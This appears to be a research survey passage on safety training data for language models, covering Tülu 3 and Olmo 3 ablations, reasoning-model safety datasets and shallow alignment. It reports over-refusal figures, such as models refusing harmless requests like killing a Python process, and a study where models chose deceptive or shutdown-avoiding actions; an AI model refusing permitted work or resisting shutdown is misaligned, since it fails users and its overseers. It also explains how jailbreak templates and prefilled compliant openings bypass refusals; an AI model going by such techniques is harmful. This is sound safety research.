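Removing the safety data took out both the refusals and the contrast examples. This could make a model worse at declining disguised requests, better or worse at answering harmless ones, or some mixture of these. The ablation table reports only the safety average, which combines these effects. Harmless requests have little weight in that average, so most of the 18-point drop must come from harmful requests that the model stopped refusing, but the table doesn't separate plain requests from disguised ones.

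### Other data that change the safety score

Three more ablations removed general data but kept every safety example, so they roughly test whether the share of safety data matters when the number of safety examples is fixed. The shares below are calculated from the published dataset sizes.

| Data removed | Safety share of what remains | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 13% | 95.2 |
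| Problems and instructions written for invented personas | 17% | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 18% | 93.5 |

Removing WildChat raised the safety score the most, even though it barely changed the safety data's share of the training mix. Removing the mathematics data increased that share the most but improved the score less. The content of the removed data therefore seems to matter more than the share, although all four scores are close to the maximum and a two-point difference between single runs could be chance.

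WildChat contains real users' attempts to get around refusals. Ai2 deleted 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations because they overlapped with the safety tests, a much higher rate than for WildJailbreak or WildGuardMix. GPT-4 refused some of these requests and presumably complied with others, so the same dataset can teach a model to refuse plain requests but comply when they are disguised in certain ways. Removing WildChat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5.

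*Follow the Gradient* (2026) searches the whole Tülu 3 mix for harmful influences and introduces SafeTulu, a version with 20% of the data removed. The method compares gradients, the changes to the weights that each example would cause, and drops the examples whose gradients are closest to those of known harmful responses. Arithmetic word problems were disproportionately among those removed, though they contain nothing dangerous and a filter that checked only for harmful text would have kept them. Why their gradients resemble those of harmful responses is an open question that other researchers could investigate using the released data.

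### What preference tuning and reinforcement learning did to the refusals

The 93.1 belongs to an intermediate model. By the end of training, the safety average of the 8-billion-parameter model had fallen to 85.5.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
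| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak test set | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Without the safety data, the model still refused nearly as many of HarmBench's plain requests, but it refused far fewer disguised requests. The "Do Anything Now" templates account for more than half of the total loss. The number of these prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from about 35 to 114 out of 300. The XSTest score improved, probably because the model answered more harmless requests.

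The 70-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, falling from 94.4 to 89.0 and then to 88.3. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, changed less, going from 87.7 to 85.5 and then to 86.7.

Ai2's way of choosing preferred answers may explain this. The preference data included prompts from all three safety datasets, but GPT-4o rated the candidate answers on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, not on harmlessness. A polite refusal could easily be rated below an answer that did what the user asked. The reinforcement learning stage then rewarded correct mathematics and following exact instructions, but not refusing.

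Lambert and colleagues did not take the model without safety data through these later stages. The 18-point difference therefore applies only to the instruction-tuned models, and we cannot tell how much of it would have remained in the finished assistant.

### The same safety prompts in Olmo 3

Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts for Olmo 3, which it released in late 2025. The two main versions are Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Their instruction-tuning mixes were more than twice the size of Tülu 3's, so the safety data made up a much smaller share.

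| Mix | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |

For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated new responses to the safety prompts, each with a chain of thought before the answer.

The next table shows results for both 32-billion-parameter models over the course of training. It lists the harmful and harmless halves of the WildJailbreak test set separately, while the safety average combines them.

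| Model and stage | Harmful disguised requests refused | Harmless disguised requests answered | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 83.5% | 86.9% | 92.1 |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 51.5% | 99.6% | 88.9 |
| Instruct, final (3.1) | 60.5% | 98.8% | 89.5 |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 17.6% | 99.2% | 64.8 |
| Think, after preference tuning | 17.5% | 99.6% | 65.3 |
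| Think, final (3.0) | 25.6% | 99.7% | 68.8 |
| Think, final (3.1) | 71.7% | 92.3% | 83.6 |

After instruction tuning, Instruct's safety average was close to Tülu 3's, even though safety data made up a smaller share of its training data. This fits the other evidence that halving the share matters little when the number of safety examples stays the same, but the base model and much of the general data also differed.

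Preference tuning lowered Instruct's average by only three points, but refusals of harmful disguised requests fell by 32 points and answers to harmless ones rose by almost 13. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones.

The Think model had nearly as many safety examples, from the same sources, but refused only 17.6% of the disguised harmful requests. It did better on plain ones, refusing or safely answering 66.5% of HarmBench. The number of safety examples would not have predicted such a gap between the two versions. The effects of reasoning training, covered in the next section, help explain it.

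Researchers at Ai2 and elsewhere have since reused the Olmo 3 recipe. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from Ai2, applied it in *Olmo Hybrid* to a 7-billion-parameter model with a different internal design. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the Instruct data on models they had pretrained themselves, and found a limit to what the safety examples cover. (They put the number at 150,000, but Ai2's published counts add up to about 110,000.)

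Tice and colleagues had models choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. One model, trained on many synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, chose the bad action 9% of the time before instruction tuning and slightly more often afterwards, when tested without a special system prompt. They attribute this to a mismatch between these scenarios and the Olmo 3 safety data, which mostly concern users who ask for dangerous or toxic material. Training on a hundred thousand examples of declining such requests may do little to improve a model's own conduct.

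### The jump in Olmo 3.1

Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, refused more disguised harmful requests than version 3.0. Refusals of the "Do Anything Now" prompts rose from 20.2% to 54.7%, and the HarmBench score rose from 73.5 to 89.7.

The only change Ettinger and colleagues describe is more reinforcement learning. They continued the version 3.0 run, which they had stopped after 750 steps, to 2,300 steps. According to Ai2's announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, this took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with extra passes over the same dataset. The announced gains were in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The technical report says most other benchmarks stayed about the same, apart from a fall in AlpacaEval, but its results table shows the safety average rising by nearly 15 points.

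Version 3.1 also refused more of the harmless disguised requests than version 3.0 did, 7.7% compared with 0.3%. On XSTest, where the harmless requests are plain, the combined score fell from 93.9 to 91.8. This is a much better trade-off than K2-V2's, but part of the gain came from refusing more of everything that looks like an attack.

A separate run suggests that the reinforcement learning itself is the cause. AIML-TUDA, a research group in Darmstadt, made *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* by giving the 7-billion-parameter model one extra pass of reinforcement learning without changing anything else in the recipe. The group also reports stronger safety and about the same reasoning performance.

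This training may have taught refusal through safety prompts in its general chat data. The dataset has about 105,000 prompts in four categories (mathematics, programming, precise instructions and general chat), none of which is safety. However, 7,129 of the chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 instruction mix, 11.8% of which is safety data. If Ai2's sampling and filtering kept that proportion, about 840 of these prompts came from the safety datasets. For prompts with a reference answer, a judge model scores each response by comparing it with that answer, and the reference answer to a harmful request would often be a refusal. If so, the longer run would have rewarded refusals many more times.

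Ettinger and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and there are others. The judge also scored open-ended chat without a reference answer, and it may have given higher scores to cautious responses. Repeating the longer run without the Tülu 3 safety prompts would show whether a few hundred unlabelled examples were responsible.

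## Reasoning models: about a thousand examples, and what they cost

Olmo 3 Think refused few disguised requests despite its 86,000 safety examples, and other reasoning models had similar problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, along with smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's output. Researchers soon found that these R1-distilled models, and others like them, complied with many harmful requests. They began to add a round of safety training after the reasoning training, which again raised the question of how many examples a model needs. They also had to consider that the extra round could damage the model's reasoning.

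### What reasoning training does to refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a Qwen chat model of the same size. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails. Among the reasoning models, the rate was 60.4% for s1.1-32B, 50.7% for DeepSeek's distilled model and 29.5% for LIMO.

Huang and colleagues treat the chat model as the starting point of all three, which would mean that reasoning training removed refusals from each of them. This is doubtful for DeepSeek's model, because *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists its starting point as a Qwen base model. The 8-billion-parameter distilled model also comes from a base model, in its case Llama. A base model has few refusals to lose, so the later safety round may be teaching these models to refuse more than restoring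 refusals they had lost. The figures for s1.1 and LIMO are better evidence that reasoning training removes refusals.

The likely cause is the training data. Each reasoning example pairs a hard problem with a long attempt to solve it, and hardly any end in a refusal.

### From 40,000 examples to 1,000

Jiang and colleagues made SafeChain, the first safety dataset with long chains of thought. They drew 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each one five times, and kept an instruction only if Llama Guard rated all five responses safe. The resulting dataset has 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same instructions with safe responses from GPT-3.5, without chains of thought. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, then accuracy in mathematics and programming.

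| Model and training data | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| with GPT-3.5 responses | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| with SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| with GPT-3.5 responses | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |
| with SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |

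On the same instructions, training on GPT-3.5 responses made the models safe but cut their score on one programming test by more than half. Training on SafeChain preserved that score, but more than a third of the models' responses were still unsafe. SafeChain's filter may partly explain this, because it removed every request that had drawn even one unsafe response. The set therefore probably lacks the requests that these models are least likely to refuse. The harmless half of WildJailbreak also passes such a filter more easily, so SafeChain probably contains fewer than 20,000 harmful requests.

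*STAR-1* used a much smaller set. It started with half a million collected instructions, removed near-duplicates to leave 40,961, and sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each request with the written safety policy for its category in the prompt, an approach OpenAI had introduced as deliberative alignment. GPT-4o scored every response for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 earned full marks on all three.

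To get from there to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers gave each example $x$ a discard score

$$
P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\, p_c(x)
$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the set that comes from the same source and $p_c$ the share in the same category. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest score, which thins out the most crowded combinations.

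They trained five R1-distilled models on the resulting dataset for five passes in batches of 128, which comes to only about 40 weight updates. The safety column shows the average score on four benchmarks, and the reasoning column shows the average on five.

| Model size | Safe responses (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
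| 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Safety scores rose by 40 points on average and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. The drop in reasoning could easily be noise, because one of the tests, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and one more wrong answer on it lowers a model's average reasoning score by 0.7 points.

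The same experiments also varied the amount of SafeChain data. On the two smallest models, 1,000 random SafeChain examples produced 66% and 67% safe responses, and all 40,000 produced 71% on both. Using forty times as much data raised the share of safe responses by about four points, while switching to STAR-1 raised it by more than 20. The comparison favors STAR-1 somewhat, because all its requests are harmful and a random SafeChain sample contains many that are not.

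*R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) also shortens each example. Its dataset has 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The chain of thought restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stops or solves the problem. The next table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, with harmful compliance averaged over three test sets.

| Training set | Examples | Tokens per example | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
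|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 79.4 | 99.6 | 58.1 |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 1,052 | 72.1 | 99.2 | 56.7 |
| SafeChain sample | 1,000 | | 72.2 | 99.2 | 61.1 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 359 | 17.5 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| R1-ACT | 1,000 | 171 | 9.8 | 88.0 | 59.8 |

One pass over SafeChain covers about 42 million tokens, compared with 171,000 for R1-ACT. The 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal; without them, this model answered only 25% of the harmless requests. But on the 7-billion-parameter model, adding them raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 17%.

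### Choosing 700 examples out of 40,000

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, selected their examples based on the model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from that activity at one token. In poorly aligned models, the estimate rose along the chain of thought, levelled off at a high value, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

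They scored each of 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples by the size of this drop,

$$
\text{MS} = I - I'
$$

where $I$ is the level on the plateau and $I'$ the level at the end, and kept the 700 with the largest drops. These should be the requests where the model comes closest to refusing and then complies.

Training on the 700 examples made the models almost as safe as training on the full set of 40,000, though the full set did better on every test. On JailbreakBench, a set of direct requests, the small set cut attack success from about 32% to 5% on the 8-billion-parameter distilled model and 3% on the 7-billion one, while the full set cut it to 2.5% and 1%. On disguised WildJailbreak requests, attack success ended at 6% for both models with the small set and at 1% or 2% with the full one. General ability fell slightly less with the small set, by about one point on the MMLU-Pro knowledge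 test compared with two or more for the full set.

The results table has no random sample of 700 examples, so it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed. A language model judge picked a separate set of 5,600 examples, which worked about as well as the selected 700 on the larger model and better on the smaller one.

### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues found a far larger drop than STAR-1's 1.1 points. They trained s1.1-32B for five passes over either 1,000 directly harmful requests from SafeChain or 1,000 examples from their own set, DirectRefusal, which pairs every harmful question with the same short piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. All figures are percentages.

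| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| with SafeChain sample | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain and by 30.91 with DirectRefusal. Training on DirectRefusal's short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at these tests than the chat model it came from. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax and suggest it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

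The loss of reasoning ability from safety training varies widely. On DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, the same SafeChain sample lowered the GPQA score by only one point, though it also did little for safety. The learning rate in these experiments was five times the one used for STAR-1. The content of DirectRefusal probably matters as well, because a model trained on the same short thought a thousand times may start to produce short reasoning for every prompt. Similarly, In and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on refusals with no reasoning cut its accuracy from 72.6% to 55.8%. Adding their three-step reasoning to the same training brought it back to 69.8%.

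### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the safety examples and the model being trained. Another model usually writes the examples, so training on them pulls the target model away from its own way of writing and reasoning. One of the researchers, Tiansheng Huang, also led the original study.

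Their remedy is to have the target model rephrase each chain of thought and answer before training on them. If the new version is too long or only comments on the task, they keep the original. They tested this on s1.1-7B, which had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its accuracy to 18.5%, while training on the reworded data lowered it to 48.7%. The two figures were 21.1% and 42.3% for R1-ACT, and 40.7% and 44.1% for STAR-1. Safety stayed above 96% throughout.

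Rewording therefore recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Mismatch may not fully explain even the DirectRefusal result. Rewording turns DirectRefusal's single repeated thought into many different ones, and the gain could come from that variety. STAR-1's reasoning was already varied, which would explain why rewording helped it less. Training on the original STAR-1 data lowered this model's score by 17 points, compared with an average of 1.1 in the experiments that introduced the set, so the model and the training settings must account for a large part of the loss.

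Accuracy fell further as the number of unreworded examples grew. When Xie and colleagues increased a DirectRefusal sample from 100 to 300 and then 600 examples, accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became less similar to its earlier ones. In a second test, they kept the total at 600 and raised the reworded share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two tests gave different accuracies for 600 unreworded examples (16.4% and 29.0%), so the exact values deserve little weight, but the direction is clear in both, and extra safety examples can harm a reasoning model well before they number a thousand.

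A follow-up suggests that self-written data still carry a cost. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the target model write its own safety examples under an instruction to refuse. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared this with a method that uses no fixed responses at all. The model answers a prompt $x$ in its own way, and a frozen copy of it, which also sees a safety instruction $c$, supplies a target at every token. In simplified form, training minimizes

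$$
\sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)
$$

where $y_{<k}$ is what the model has written so far and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its predictions are from the copy's. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. For harmless prompts, $c$ is an instruction to be helpful.

Across five models, reasoning accuracy averaged 68.3% before safety training, 64.8% after training on self-written examples and 67.9% with the new method. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 54% to 17% with self-written examples and to 12% with the new method. ThinkSafe reports a smaller gap on the smallest of these models, where its fixed examples came close to a method like the new one in both safety and reasoning, with much less training time.

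### Activating what the model already has

In and colleagues claim that tiny datasets work because reasoning models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones but fail to apply this while they reason. They asked two distilled models to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and the models did about as well as ordinary chat models. They then added a sentence before each request telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Harmful compliance fell from about 80% to between 51% and 55%, with no training.

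Jiang and colleagues got a larger effect by skipping the reasoning. Forcing the 7-billion-parameter distilled model to begin with an empty thinking section raised safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 99.7%. Yin and colleagues reduced attack success to below 10% by switching off 3% of the attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers. None of these interventions taught the model anything new about harm.

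Xie and colleagues took the idea to its limit by training s1.1-7B on ten examples.

| Training set | Examples | Safe responses (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

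Ten examples can't cover every kind of harm, so they must have activated something the model had already learned. The last column suggests this was mostly a tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, and the full set, which also includes harmless ones, did much better.

Some failures also don't fit the claim. After R1-ACT training, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled a question about making and storing chlorine gas at home "for educational purposes" as not harmful, and went on to help. It labelled a request to kill a Python process as potentially harmful and refused. In both cases the model made the assessment but got it wrong, so activating the assessment more reliably would not have helped.

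### Does thinking make refusals sounder?

STAR-1 and R1-ACT both assume that a model that reasons about safety will judge better when to refuse. Removing the chains of thought from STAR-1 reduced safe responses from 90% to 54% on the smallest distilled model and from 95% to 90% on the 8-billion-parameter one. But on ordinary chat models, the version without reasoning worked slightly better. The chains of thought may therefore help distilled models more by matching their usual format than by making them deliberate.

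Jiang and colleagues found that forcing the 70-billion-parameter distilled model to keep thinking raised its rate of safe responses on StrongReject from 55% to 87%. Giving it an empty thinking section raised the rate to nearly 100%.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested the assumption on four newer open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B). They trained a probe to predict whether a model would end up refusing, using the model's internal activity at the first thinking token, before it had written any reasoning. Given one refusal and one compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A control that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

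They also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After the first fifth of the thinking, it averaged below 0.2, which is roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. The later text often looked like deliberation, but 71% to 92% of the switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance had no significant effect on the answer.

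Turning on thinking changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS refused both more often.

An early prediction doesn't prove that the thinking has no effect. Many requests are clear enough not to need deliberation, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, and the few switches that did matter nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. Their account is also hard to reconcile with the late drop that Yin and colleagues observed, though the two probes may measure different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could be detecting a dangerous topic, while Ri and colleagues trained theirs on what the model actually did with both kinds of request.

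Ri and colleagues then retrained the four models on STAR-1 and tested them on 2,500 harmful requests, chosen from harder benchmarks, and 2,885 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 41.0 | 6.0 → 45.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 39.2 | 21.2 → 49.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 35.8 | 38.5 → 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 71.7 | 44.9 → 14.8 |

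STAR-1 reduced harmful compliance on the first three models but increased over-refusal, and on Qwen3-8B over-refusal rose by about as much as harmful compliance fell. R1-ACT did worse, raising over-refusal on all four models and harmful compliance on three. GPT-OSS had been the most resistant to harmful requests, but STAR-1 made it comply with far more of them. STAR-1's thousand examples, written by DeepSeek-R1, may have overwritten some of OpenAI's safety training.

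## Why few examples can suffice: training mostly changes the first words

Ten examples were enough to make the reasoning model s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests. That is too few to teach a model what burglary is or how to write a polite refusal. One explanation is that the base model has already learned most of this, and safety training mainly changes how the model begins its answer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that examine answers one token at a time.

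### What the base model already has

Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model should be able to continue one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave each model the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and began each answer with the first words of a refusal. The model wrote the rest, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was harmful. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful.

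| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When given the first five words of a refusal, models without any safety training gave harmful answers almost as rarely as the chat versions, which did so for 0% and 2.1% of the same requests. More complete openings worked better, presumably because a model can continue "I apologize" with "for the delay" and then answer. The chat models almost always begin with such phrases on their own. Llama's started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

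The researchers decided when to refuse by supplying the opening only for harmful requests, so the experiment didn't test whether the base models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-4 judged the answers only for harmfulness, so some of the "safe" ones may have been poor refusals or rambling text.

A few examples in the prompt can do much the same without any training. In Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, the base Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 66% of the requests in AdvBench. Urial, a method that puts a few sample exchanges before the request, reduced this to 7%. Training the base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, which include only 13 toxic or malicious prompts, raised the rate from 66% to 84%. A model that learns to answer in the style of an assistant therefore also needs some indication that an assistant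 refuses harmful requests.

*Response Tuning*, a method from *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), trains a model on responses without showing it the requests they answer, including the requests that were refused. Training makes a response $y$ more probable on its own, rather than after a request $x$. The researchers took 1,000 responses from Alpaca, LIMA or Dolly, another instruction dataset, and added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset.

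The resulting models still learned to refuse unsafe requests, as scored by a judge model that had labelled 98% of 120 check responses correctly.

Bayes' rule suggests how a model could match a refusal to a request without having seen such a pair:

$$
p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\, p(x \mid y)
$$

Training on responses alone raises $p(y)$, the general probability of a refusal. Pretraining supplies $p(x \mid y)$, which measures how well a request fits a response. A refusal that explains why burglary is illegal fits a question about breaking into a house much better than a question about pancakes. The refusals in this experiment stated their reasons, which probably helped, because bare "I can't help with that" responses would give the model far less to match to a request.

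Base models also appear to distinguish harmful requests internally. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a "refusal direction", a pattern in a chat model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the corresponding base models, the same pattern was strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. The researchers conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites later work in which base models already refused some harmful instructions. This is consistent with the base Llama answering 31% of requests harmlessly without help.

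The pattern in a base model may represent "dangerous topic" more than "refuse this". Safety training would then need to connect the two, and a modest number of examples could plausibly be enough.

### Where the trained model departs from the base model

If safety training mainly attaches a refusal opening to harmful requests, the trained model and its base should differ most at the start of an answer. Researchers test this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' predictions at each position $k$:

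$$
D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}
$$

Here "aligned" means the version with safety training, $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose only "I" and "Sure" are possible. If the base model gives them 10% and 90% and the aligned model gives them 95% and 5%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the base model gives them 50% each and the aligned model gives them 60% and 40%, it is only 0.02.

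Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request from a GPT-3.5 model whose safeguards no longer worked. They then compared how the base versions of Llama and Gemma and the safety-trained chat versions predicted each token of those answers. The chat models' predictions differed strongly from the base models' over the first few tokens but were much closer to them later in the answer.

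Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 later. Since the later value is well above zero, safety training also changed the rest of the answer. But some of that difference may be stylistic, because the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

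Chen and colleagues froze all of the base Llama 2 except its final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. They then trained an adjustment to that layer to reproduce the chat model's predictions. The parts of the model that relate words to one another did not change.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful responses, AdvBench | Mathematics accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
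| Base | 66% | 3.7% |
| Base with adjusted final layer | 0% | 14.0% |
| Chat version | 0% | 23.0% |

The adjusted layer reproduced the chat model's whole improvement on AdvBench but only about half of its gain in mathematics. The safety result was the same for the 13-billion-parameter model. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens, and the adjusted layer removed nearly all of the divergence there. It matched the chat model less closely at later positions.

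These results show that a simple change can produce refusals of direct requests. They don't show that Meta's own safety training changed only the final layer. Refusing disguised requests, which AdvBench doesn't include, might need deeper changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that this whole line of work suggests some refusal behavior is modular but doesn't establish that later training affects only style.

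### What happens when the first words go wrong

A harmful answer $h$ needs both a harmful opening $h_1$ and a harmful continuation $h_{>1}$, so its probability is a product:

$$
p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)
$$

Training can make the product small by reducing only the first factor. In the table, which uses invented numbers, this factor is the chance that an answer opens by complying.

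| Model | Opens by complying | Turns harmful after such an opening | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| After training that changes only the opening | 1% | 85% | 0.85% |
| The same trained model, when a compliant opening is already in place | 100% | 85% | 85% |

An ordinary safety test measures the second row, so the model looks almost perfectly safe. The continuation is as dangerous as before, but the model rarely produces it during the test.

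Real chat models come close to this. When Qi and colleagues' aligned models were given the beginning of a harmful response to continue, the rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to more than half. The models still often avoided harm, so their training had probably left some protection beyond the opening. Researchers call this pattern shallow alignment. It offers a common explanation for several kinds of attack, since many of them work by making a compliant opening more likely.

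Models are also vulnerable after the opening of an answer. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tested two chat models on answers that began as refusals but contained a short harmful passage further on. The models usually continued the harmful passage, even after many tokens of refusal. They seem to continue in the answer's most recent direction, so a refusal opening protects the rest of an answer only while nothing interrupts the refusal.

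### Why the change stays near the beginning

Two different gaps in what the model learns could explain why its predictions at later positions stay so similar to the base model's after training, and both probably contribute.

Qi and colleagues attribute training's effect mostly on the first words to the data. People write the example responses for supervised training, and nobody would naturally write half of a set of burglary instructions and then refuse. A typical safety example is a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal, so the model gets no examples of what to do 30 tokens into a harmful answer.

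Reinforcement learning largely leaves this problem in place, even though the model generates its own responses and is rewarded for good ones. At first some responses are harmful and earn low rewards, but the model soon learns to open with a refusal and almost never begins a harmful response again. Training then has hardly any harmful beginnings to correct, so the model's behavior after one changes little.

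The other cause is that the later tokens of a refusal provide a weaker learning signal. When the sample response contains a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, has size

$$
\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}\right| = 1 - p
$$

If the base model gives "I" a probability of 2% as the first token after a harmful request, the training signal for that token is 0.98 (one minus the probability). Once the answer reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model may already give "request" a probability of 95%, so the signal is only 0.05 and the model has little left to learn from that token.

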